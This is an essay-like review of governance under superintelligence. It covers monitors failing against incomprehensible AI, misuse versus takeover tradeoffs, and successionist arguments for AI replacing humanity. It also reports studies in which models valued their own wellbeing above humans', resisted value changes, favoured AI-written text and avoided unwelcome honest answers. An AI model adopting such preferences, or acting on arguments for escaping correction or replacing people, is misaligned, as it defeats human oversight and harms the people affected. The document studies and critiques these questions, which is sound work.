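When officials dominate people, the usual remedy is to reform the institution by tightening oversight, narrowing its powers or replacing the officials. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that such reforms don't address the cause when domination comes from the capability gap. Theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Political theorists have never had to state this assumption because it has always been true.

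Central banks show how oversight works when overseers can judge performance for themselves. Central bankers know more about interest rates than legislators do, but legislators can read the bank's published minutes, question its governor and appoint someone else. If the minutes are vague, the other two checks still work. Rost expects a superintelligent regulator to weaken all three together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. This could make abuses much more likely to go unnoticed. Three independent checks that each miss one abuse in ten will all miss the same abuse only one time in a thousand, but if all three rely on the same judgement, and that judgement fails one time in ten, they will all miss it one time in ten.

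Better tools for reading an AI's reasoning would only partly help. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see how the AI reached a decision, from incomprehensibility, where they can see every step and still can't follow it. A patient reader can follow a 200-page court judgment because the judge thinks in much the same way. A superintelligence that limited itself to reasoning people could follow might lose the advantage that made it worth consulting. People could try to judge it by its results instead, but it might be able to influence the measures they used.

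Rost considers a much milder AI than Goertzel's nanny. It has authority over one defined area, human institutions can suspend it and must periodically reauthorise it, and it at least tries to do its job. It still fails four of Rost's six tests of good government, for reasons that would apply however people built it. One reason is that the limits on its authority would tend to weaken over time. Legislatures might give it new areas because it had done well in the old one, and an emergency might lead it to exceed its mandate.

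Ancient Rome faced the same difficulty with its dictators, who took full authority in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. Goertzel's AI nanny would rule for 400 times as long as a Roman dictator's longest term, and the people it ruled could do nothing to it.

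A critic could say that any ruler people can't understand was bound to fail Rost's tests, which come from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that the tests separate problems of design from problems that need new political theory. For example, several superintelligences that checked one another would remove the reliance on a single system. They might also reduce domination, but rivalry between barons didn't by itself free the peasants who lived among them, so people would probably need some control over the balance between the systems.

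### An AI that does what its owners want

A perfectly obedient AI would not dominate the people it obeyed, but it could help them dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a misaligned superintelligence may take over, while one that does what its operators want could give them far more power than any existing technology, which they may use to take over themselves. The operators could seize control in secret, or use the AI to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders.

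Tyrants have needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can desert, leak secrets or work slowly. An obedient AI could do those jobs without refusing. It could also read every message and listen to every lesson, which no secret police has had the staff to do. Its owners would have the same reason as a power-seeking AI to ban research on rival systems, and the same reasons as any dictator to control what people read and whom they meet. If the AI kept following their orders after they died, the restrictions could continue.

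In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse include AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges they expect from rapid AI progress. The danger also exists between countries, which currently have no government above them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a state that gained a decisive lead through superintelligence could rule the others. They add that an AI that escaped human control might become the ruler itself, and that a race between states encourages carelessness about safety.

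Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between the risks of takeover and misuse. They don't call it a strict dilemma, because people could in principle avoid both. An AI might serve everyone whose interests matter morally, or it might be aligned well enough to prevent a takeover but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. But partial alignment could also make an AI useful for a catastrophic crime while leaving the risk of takeover almost unchanged.

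Dictators' plans take years and change along the way, so it matters whether an AI's goals change with them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static when an AI's goals match its operators' present goals but may not follow later changes. Under dynamic alignment, the AI adjusts whenever its operators change their minds. A dynamically aligned AI is less likely to turn against its operators, who are then more likely to be able to use it to oppress others.

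Current training methods probably involve the tradeoff. Developers use human ratings to train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first two qualities make a system more useful to anyone, including people with terrible aims, and training for harmlessness is supposed to compensate. But users keep finding ways around that training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. A model's designers can use the same training methods to give it new goals, so they don't need to trick it. Many safety researchers want an AI to accept correction and shutdown, but even that willingness would let whoever controlled the system turn it to other purposes.

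An AI could instead have a firm goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a very capable AI with such a goal to succeed in most cases. But it would have to disobey its owners when it judged their orders wrong, and many buyers would not want such an assistant. If its judgement were poor, it might also resist people who tried to correct it. An AI that nobody could use to oppress people would therefore begin to resemble the guardian that Sparrow objects to.

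Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about measures that reduce both risks, such as easing the race between companies and between states, and requiring outsiders to assess systems before release. They think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. An oppressor needs access to the system and other resources, and people can withhold both. Rost's problem is also less severe here, because the owners are human, so a court can understand what they are doing. But the court has to act early, since an AI that could put its owners in power could probably also protect them from judges.

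### What should an AI do when people choose badly?

Engineers might try to avoid both the guardian and the tyrant's servant by building an AI that valued people's ability to run their own lives, but they would have to be careful about how it did so. An AI that tried to give people as many days of free choice as possible would forbid the climb. The climber has about 40 years left, or 14,600 days, so a one in 10,000 chance of death would take away about a day and a half on average, while forbidding the climb would take away only one day. For the same reason, the AI would ban motorcycles, cigarettes and most exploration, leaving people as restricted as they were under the humanoids.

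An AI that respected people's choices, without trying to maximise how many they had, would tell the climber the odds, offer her a better rope and let her go. Luck mentions the philosopher John Kleinig, who accepts some direct interference with people for their own good if it respects how they rank their interests. An AI that followed this rule could stop the climber from using a frayed rope she hadn't noticed, because she wants to come home, but it could not keep her off the mountain just because it thought climbing was a waste of time.

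When people endanger others, the AI has to decide how much harm justifies stopping them. In Luck's examples, outsiders should leave alone a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but should stop one who burns the child with a cigarette. Luck expects a superintelligence to distinguish such cases much more precisely than people do. It might well predict the consequences better, but many disputes over raising children are about which consequences matter, and better predictions would not settle them.

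Even an AI that never forbade anything could leave people with little choice. When a doctor refuses to prescribe a drug, the patient can see another doctor, but if one AI ran all the laboratories and factories, its refusal to help would work as a ban. An AI that could talk anyone into anything might also let people make every decision and still determine what they decided. To respect their choices, it would have to give them reasons they could examine, and sometimes lose an argument even when it was right. Asimov's Machines don't do this, because they hide the disagreement from their opponents.

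People might also willingly give up their power to choose, perhaps by voting to let an AI govern forever or by gradually leaving everything to it. A dynamically aligned AI would carry out the vote. An AI with the fixed goal of keeping people in charge would refuse, and would hold later generations to a decision its builders made. As a compromise, an AI could delay, ask again and keep every transfer of power reversible, as some constitutions do with amendments. It would also have to accept Rost's point that communities can reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when someone else would govern them better.

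Sparrow would still object that people were free only as long as the AI kept valuing their choices. To escape domination in Pettit's sense, they would need the power to overrule the AI or switch it off, and the AI would have to be unable to take that power away. But people might use that power badly, to stop the AI from ending an epidemic or, in Luck's story, from saving the aliens. An AI that left people free in this sense would sometimes have to let them cause a disaster it could have prevented.

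## Should people stay in charge if machines become better minds?

Most writers who fear a superintelligence assume that people should keep deciding their own future, even if they sometimes choose badly. A small group of technologists disagrees, and some of them would be content for AI to replace humanity.

### Page, Musk and the "specieist"

At his birthday party in July 2015, Elon Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Page thought people would one day merge with intelligent machines, and that different kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to the digital life of the future.

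Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the guests, and the physicist Max Tegmark describes the evening in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page accuses Musk of treating some life forms as inferior just because they are based on silicon instead of carbon. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who notes that Page also called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The date of the quarrel is less certain, but Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party.

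Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so it helped his case to say that he had founded it to protect humanity. Metz and colleagues write that he was also motivated by anger at losing DeepMind, an AI laboratory he had invested in, to Google.

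The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise how people treat animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argued for protecting weak creatures from strong ones, on the grounds that a given amount of pain matters equally whichever species feels it. Page applied the word to minds that he expected to become stronger than people. Such minds would need much less protection than animals do.

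### Cosmists and Terrans

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected this kind of quarrel to end in a war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he described three camps divided over "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines with godlike intelligence. Cosmists would build artilects because they think creating such minds matters more on a cosmic scale than the survival of one species. Terrans would stop the Cosmists because an artilect might exterminate humanity. Cyborgists would try to avoid the choice by turning themselves into artilects.

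De Garis reasoned that the Terrans would have to attack before the artilects became too powerful to stop. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves, and a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions. He leaned towards the Cosmists, although the prospect of war horrified him.

So far, people's values have been a poor guide to which side they work for. Musk talks like a Terran, but he helped found OpenAI and now owns another AI company. Metz and colleagues observe that many of the people who say they fear AI most are also among the most determined to build it, because each believes only they can make it safe.

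### The case for a successor

Successionists first argue that a mind can matter without a biological brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), imagined a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain a little at a time with electronics that do the same work. The patient keeps talking and notices no change. It's hard to name the moment when the person disappears, and if there is no such moment, a mind can survive without living cells. A sceptic can answer that the patient would report feeling fine even if they were no longer conscious, because the new parts produce the same speech as the old ones. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only machines that copy what a brain does, and an AI with a very different design might still feel nothing.

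If digital minds can matter, they might also have better lives than people. A mind that could back itself up need not fear death or dementia, and it might enjoy music and friendships too complex for a human to follow. People often say a human life is worth more than a mouse's because a human can understand, love and plan more. By the same reasoning, the life of a mind that could do these things far better than humans can would be worth more than a human life. Critics can avoid this conclusion by refusing to rank lives by ability, since hardly anyone thinks Einstein's life was worth more than his neighbour's.

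The last part of the case compares human control of AI with past prejudice. Slave-owners also thought that rights belonged to their own kind. If an AI could suffer and make plans, but its owner could rewrite or delete it at will, it would be in much the same position as a slave. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, similarly claims that the argument for delaying AI assumes a preference for humans.

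This comparison gives people a strong reason not to mistreat digital minds, but much less reason to let those minds replace them. Ending slavery meant freeing the slaves, and it did not require putting them in charge of their former masters or letting the masters die out. A successionist who argues from equal rights to replacement must also assume that better minds have a stronger claim to the future than worse ones. That assumption is a ranking of lives, and opponents of prejudice have usually fought against such rankings.

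### Moravec's children and Faggella's flame

Moravec thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time and then fade away like elderly parents. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) quotes a description of the future predicted by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which calls it a "fantastic paradise". Tegmark credits Moravec's *Mind Children* with inspiring a generation of digital utopians.

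Real parents usually live alongside their grown children for decades and can have more children, whereas the humans in Moravec's comparison would be the last of their kind. The comparison also assumes that the robots inherit something their parents care about, but a machine trained on every human book might have learned only how to predict the next word.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research business, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that they would want it to take over from them. He cares more about how good the successor is than about what it descends from. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended his invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, as did staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and she describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

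Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He requires the successor to be worthy, so his argument doesn't support an unconscious machine that makes paperclips. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, let alone for bliss. Humanity could also pass consciousness on without losing it, so even a worthy successor would not require humanity to end.

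### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton gives succession its best-known argument. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and he won the Turing Award for it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued as follows:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
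3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that AI, or people who have augmented themselves with it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument up to this point is a prediction, and Patel accepted all of it, but it is open to doubt. Countries have no world government and agree on very little, yet they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step is open to the same objection as Hinton's view that a superior intelligence would dominate, because power does not depend on intelligence alone.

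In his next answer, Sutton goes beyond predicting succession and encourages people to think positively about it. He asks them to take the universe's point of view instead of a human one. Stars formed from dust, planets formed around stars, and life arose on a planet. Now living things are designing minds, and he thinks people should be proud of it. But none of his four steps includes the claim that the outcome would be good, and a correct prediction that something will happen doesn't give people a reason to welcome it.

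He is also optimistic because understanding the mind is an old human ambition. He thinks the world is in a bad state, so he is open to change, and he points out that most people already have little say over governments or atom bombs. He also thinks humans would be acting entitled if they expected the future always to suit them because they were here first. Patel answered that a future generation of humans could turn out to be Nazis, and that a Russian who hated the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming. He suggested teaching AI good values, as parents do with children.

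In reply, Sutton said that people should seek voluntary change and not impose it on anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument. If nobody can act for humanity as a whole, nobody can accept or refuse succession on its behalf. Succession is also not voluntary if it will happen whatever people want. Each person might still choose whether to merge with AI, but those who declined would have to live in a world run by the machines and the people who merged.

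Sutton has gone further elsewhere. He once asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone. He told Price that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction would be OK. That condition is very uncertain, and he didn't say how anyone could find out whether it was true. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk he gave in February, he called for decentralised cooperation with AI instead of centralised control based on fear. People who followed that advice would give up some of their means of control before they knew whether their successor was a good one.

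### Valuable to whom?

Samuel's main reply is that things are valuable only to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. Which minds exist doesn't matter to the universe, so people who gave up control for its sake would be making a sacrifice for no one.

A successionist can answer that the successors' lives would be valuable to the successors themselves, but this is true only once they exist. If people never build a blissful digital civilisation, no digital mind is deprived of bliss, whereas people who die to make room for one lose everything they have. Many philosophers find this difference important, although others think that creating a happy life is good even if nobody would have missed it. Samuel's reply is much weaker once digital minds exist, because their lives would then matter to them as human lives matter to humans.

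Another defence is that people may legitimately prefer their own kind. Parents save their own child before a stranger's, and few people think they should save the cleverer child instead. A mother would refuse to exchange her son for a kinder and happier boy. If people can reasonably be partial towards their family, they may also reasonably be partial towards their own species.

But racists also prefer their own kind, so that preference cannot justify everything. A father may spend his money on his daughter's education, but he may not burn down a school to improve her chances. By the same standard, people may decline to create their successors and may defend themselves against them, but they may not create minds that can suffer and then treat them as property.

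The blogger Scott Alexander tests the idea of self-defence in *Should The Future Be Human* (2024). He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and they are conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander thinks even Page would fight them. He doubts that this would be prejudice, since nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He also argues that aliens who planned to kill humanity would be less superior than they thought.

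Alexander would accept some AI successors to humanity. He would want them to be conscious and distinct individuals, and he hopes they would care about things like art and philosophy. He would be most willing to accept them if they did not take over by force. He doesn't expect such AI systems to appear by default. He also doubts Page's prediction that people will merge with machines, and he points to chess. For about ten years after computers overtook the best players, teams of people and computers could still beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

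### Would the successor be worth having?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject succession because they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone and then create almost nothing of worth. Their objection has little to do with loyalty to humans: in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page that accompanies their book, they say they care about the welfare of all minds, including minds that run on transistors and have values quite unlike their own. They want humanity to wait before building a superintelligence, but they think it should build one eventually.

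They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it might have no wish to fill the universe with other conscious beings. They add that most possible minds have no interest in variety or in anyone else's values. A mind like that would take resources wherever it could and prevent other civilisations from developing, including alien ones. Someone who wants the universe to contain many strange kinds of life therefore has a reason not to give absolute power to a mind that wants only one thing.

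Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI destroys humanity and several young alien civilisations, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that satisfy odd drives it picked up in training. No two puppets say the same thing, so the result is extremely complex, but the AI has no feelings and there is no audience. Soares aims the story at people who say they value complexity or intelligence for its own sake, since the future it describes would have plenty of both.

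The parable assumes that training gives an AI strange and empty goals, which Thorstad and others dispute. If a model trained on human writing came to share some human concerns, its civilisation might be much closer to what Faggella hopes for than to what Soares fears. But a successionist needs good evidence for this before the takeover, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

Anyone who accepts human extinction may choose to give up their own life, but nobody has asked the other eight billion people for their consent. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that he often hears AI researchers say that people should get out of the way. He thought that few believed this but that those few had great influence, as Landymore also reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. An employee of a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that it would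 be fine if humans did not survive, since he thought the human spirit would live on because AI systems had learned from human writing.

Successionists can point out that each generation takes over without the consent of the one before. But children share the world with their parents for many years, and they don't end the family line. No decision could get everyone's consent, including the decision to leave humans in charge. Even so, an irreversible change that could kill everyone needs more than the approval of its inventors.

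### Handing decisions to wiser machines

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should stay alive but eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The AI would have to reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change its values as a result, because an AI that only preserved present-day values would also preserve their mistakes.

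The main reason to hand control to AI is that it could become more virtuous than people, much better informed, and fast enough to keep up with a world that machines were changing. Every past society made terrible moral errors, and the present one is unlikely to be the first exception. Future errors could be far worse, because nearly everyone in the future could be digital. If humans ignored the suffering of digital minds, they could commit an atrocity on the scale of galaxies.

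Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best one, AI discovers the correct moral theory, if there is one, and acts on it. In the second, AI works out a compromise between reasonable moral views. For example, if half of humanity would accept a theory after long reflection, that theory would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. In the third, nobody steers the future toward any particular set of values, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value.

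The case for handing control to machines depends heavily on those guesses, which are based on the idea that value grows with the number of happy minds. If so, a civilisation that leaves most galaxies empty is a huge failure. Someone who thought that a few billion good human lives were already close to the best possible outcome would see little to gain from a handoff and a great deal to lose if it went wrong.

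The proposal would require strong evidence before a handoff that the AI was not secretly pursuing other aims. The AI would also have to be intelligent enough for the decisions it took on, have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and be willing to revise its values. It would have to prove itself first on smaller tasks, such as running a company. If the handoff came early, a legal process should let people take power back. Governments could also require leading AI systems from different companies to agree on a plan, so that no single company's values prevailed.

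It would be hard to test whether an AI was good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers, but notes that they disagree about the questions the AI is supposed to settle. If an AI told them that something monstrous was right, they could not easily tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog compares human oversight of a wiser AI to giving a beginner a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Unlike a chess game, though, a moral disagreement has no result that shows who was right.

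Bentham's Bulldog offers two answers to the worry that handing power to digital minds would disenfranchise humanity. The first is that digital minds might greatly outnumber people, so keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise many more beings. The second is that giving digital minds the vote would eventually transfer power democratically. But one mind, one vote works among people partly because nobody can create a majority of voters overnight. A company can copy an AI, and one that ran ten billion copies would have more votes than all humans combined.

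The other answer is a bargain in which humans would fully control the solar system and AI would use the distant galaxies to produce as much value as possible. Most people care little about those galaxies, so each side would get most of what it wanted. This looks much like the comfortable but permanently limited life people might have after an AI takeover, except that they would have chosen it. They would still depend on the AI to keep the bargain, and people who object to having even a kind master would still object.

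### Should everyone's welfare simply be added up?

Replacing people with AI is tempting partly because it could increase total wellbeing, which is a simple measure of how good an outcome is. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) imagines a billion people with deeply fulfilling lives and a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living. If each human life is worth 100 and each AI life only 0.01, the human total is 100 billion and the AI total is a trillion. Anyone who cares only about the total should replace the people. This is a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

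Hendrycks proposes a different sum. Each being's wellbeing counts in proportion to its connection with whoever is judging:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w is a being's wellbeing, and c is its connectedness, a number between 0 and 1. An egoist sets c to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, sets it to 1 for all. Hendrycks thinks the truth lies in between. He treats a self as a pattern of memories, relationships and values that extends partly into other people. A parent's pattern extends deeply into her child, so she has reason to save the child before two strangers. A community also has a pattern, made up of its laws, history and mutual trust, and its officials should judge the future from the community's point of view.

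To measure connectedness, he breaks a pattern into pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece among all those who carry it. In the simplest version, where the pieces are independent, a being's connectedness is:

c = (1/H) × sum of h/n

H is the amount of information in the whole pattern, h is the amount in one piece that the being carries, and n is how many beings carry that piece. A person who is the only one to remember something gets all the credit for it, but if a trillion AI systems know English grammar, each gets almost none.

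Suppose that only people carry nine tenths of a community's pattern, and that the AI systems also carry the remaining tenth, which is general knowledge. The results would be:

| Future | Total wellbeing | Connected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A billion fulfilled people | 100 billion | 100 |
| The same people and 100 trillion barely contented AI systems | 1.1 trillion | About 90 |
| The AI systems alone | 1 trillion | 0.001 |
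| The AI systems alone, each 100 times as happy as a person | 1 billion billion | 1,000 |

As Hendrycks intends, his method avoids replacing people with barely contented machines. But the last row shows that it could still favour replacement if the machines were happy enough and shared even a modest part of the human pattern. He could reply that a sensible measure of what they share would ignore general knowledge. An AI would then count only through its particular ties with people, and how far it could replace them would depend on how many of their memories and habits it had absorbed.

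He hopes that AI systems will come to use the same sum for themselves. An AI that shared years of private history with someone would have a reason to protect that person, because part of its own pattern would exist in them. He therefore wants personal AI systems instead of a few giant ones that treat everybody alike, and he would restrict their autonomy until they became part of a community.

Taken literally, however, the simple formula can give such an AI the wrong incentive. Suppose an AI shares a fifth of its pattern with a human friend. The AI's wellbeing is 120 and the friend's is 100. Each gets half the credit for the shared part, so the AI's sum is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100, or 118. If the friend dies and nothing else changes, the AI gets credit for the whole pattern and its sum rises to 120. Grief, or the risk of later losing the AI's own copy, could reverse this result. Hendrycks presents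 the formulas as a starting point and accepts that better measures may exist.

The method also gives less weight to strangers and newcomers than to friends, and less to people who resemble everyone else than to unusual people. Many people would accept favoring friends over strangers in private life. But a government that gave less weight to a refugee's suffering because she had no ties to the country would be acting on the kind of prejudice that the word "speciesism" was meant to expose.

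### Values or forecasts?

Much of the wider argument about AI is about what will happen, not what would be good. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 7,526 really conflicted. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. On average, 40.1 per cent of these concerned causes, such as whether good AI systems could limit the damage from a bad one. Another 25.7 per cent concerned forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and only 11.1 per cent values.

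Yann LeCun is optimistic about AI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is pessimistic, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Successionists would add a disagreement about values that this debate mostly lacks, because they deny that extinction would have to be a tragedy. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the language models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value judgements in the arguments. Koçak and colleagues found that values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of disagreements, although the sample was small. People in that debate often accepted the same evidence but still disagreed about whether friendship with a machine was real. Succession raises a similar question about whether a machine civilisation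 would count as humanity's continuation or its end.

We can separate the two kinds of disagreement by imagining that scientists could prove what a successor would be like. If they proved that it would spread through the galaxies without feeling anything, Faggella would have to reject it, because the flame would go out. If they proved that it would be conscious, kind and happy to share the universe, Alexander and Yudkowsky and Soares would have few objections left. The hard case is a successor that would flourish, but only after humanity had died out against its will. Sutton might accept it and Alexander would not, and more evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

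Yudkowsky has held both views. In 1998 he wrote that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", according to Arc. He still hopes that people will one day create minds greater than their own, but he no longer expects a more intelligent mind to be a better one.

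## How do today's AI models weigh people against AI?

Nobody can yet examine the values of a superintelligence, but researchers can test whether current models put people first. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in models' choices, because asking models directly reveals little when developers have trained them to give acceptable answers. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to choose the state of the world it preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

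The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. They then placed all the events on one scale of utility, a number for how much the model values each of them. They assumed that the utility of an event x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is then:

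P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

The function Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the model's answers.

Such a scale would not fit a model that answered at random. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has cyclical preferences. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all such sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

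### How many lives for one?

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of each good, such as people saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The slope a measures how much the model cares about numbers, and b is the utility of a single unit. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If two goods have the same slope, one unit of the first is therefore worth this many units of the second:

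exchange rate = exp[(b₁ − b₂) / a]

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In comparisons of years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. The same model might deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

The exact rates are less reliable than the order of preference, because a mild preference can produce an extreme exchange rate if the model barely distinguishes between one life and a thousand. If b is 0.7 higher for one group than for another, one life in the first group is worth two in the second when the slope is 1, but about 1,100 when the slope is 0.1.

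Trends across models of different sizes matter more for predictions about a superintelligence than GPT-4o's opinions do. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show active resistance. Larger models also disliked outcomes that would give an AI power by force, and their values were more alike, probably because they had learned from overlapping data. If values keep converging, superintelligences from different companies could have the same faults and would be worse at checking one another than Rost hopes.

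### How much depends on the question?

A forced choice can make a model look more decisive than it is, because it produces a winner even when the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of 24 models, let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that a model is indifferent, since many people would also say "it depends" if a stranger asked them to choose between two lives.

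Models also tend to choose an option because of its position in the list. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option was better in every respect. It decided 14 per cent when each option had some advantage, and 42 per cent when the two were equally good.

Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which stops a habit of answering "A" from creating a false preference. But a model that always answers "A" will then choose each option half the time and look indifferent, even though its answers are no evidence of what it prefers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem and also reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted the models' answers, although the differences between models largely remained.

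Models' survey answers can be even less stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that reversing the answer scale, or changing how a model had to state its answer, often shifted the results by more than human cultures differ from one another.

These criticisms most weaken claims about small differences. A strong preference can persist when the layout changes, as the 1,260 comparisons show, and random answers would have produced more cycles. GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own wellbeing would be much stronger evidence if it also held when the model was offered a neutral option and when the question was worded in different ways.

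### Do stated preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the utility measurements on seven models, asking about policies and about saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions and of animals of different species. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for checking.

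They then invented a competition. A model had to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or translate a Chinese text. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The researchers compared entries written for an outcome near the top of the model's ranking with entries for one near the bottom. A panel of three AI judges chose the better entry without seeing what it would fund. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

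The models could do better work. When the researchers urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with ordinary ones. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2 per cent. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no cause. So some consequences do affect a model's work, probably because training has taught it to avoid them, but how a model ranked more ordinary outcomes had no detectable effect on its work.

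The competition measured only effort, so preferences might still influence models' decisions, just as a biased judge can write equally careful rulings for everyone and still favour one side. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. Also, none of the promised outcomes set people against AI.

Preferences also affect which work a model takes on. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, many of which the aims of training did not explain. Avoiding tedious work is very different from valuing AI above people, but if the pattern continues, a superintelligence could have firm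 preferences that its developers did not intend and could not have predicted from its training.

### Do models favour what other models write?

An AI could put people at a disadvantage without comparing the value of lives, for example by preferring offers written by other AIs. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave five models two descriptions each of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the option with the model-written description.

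*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the results from 21,828 recorded choices. All five models chose the product with GPT-4's description between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges.

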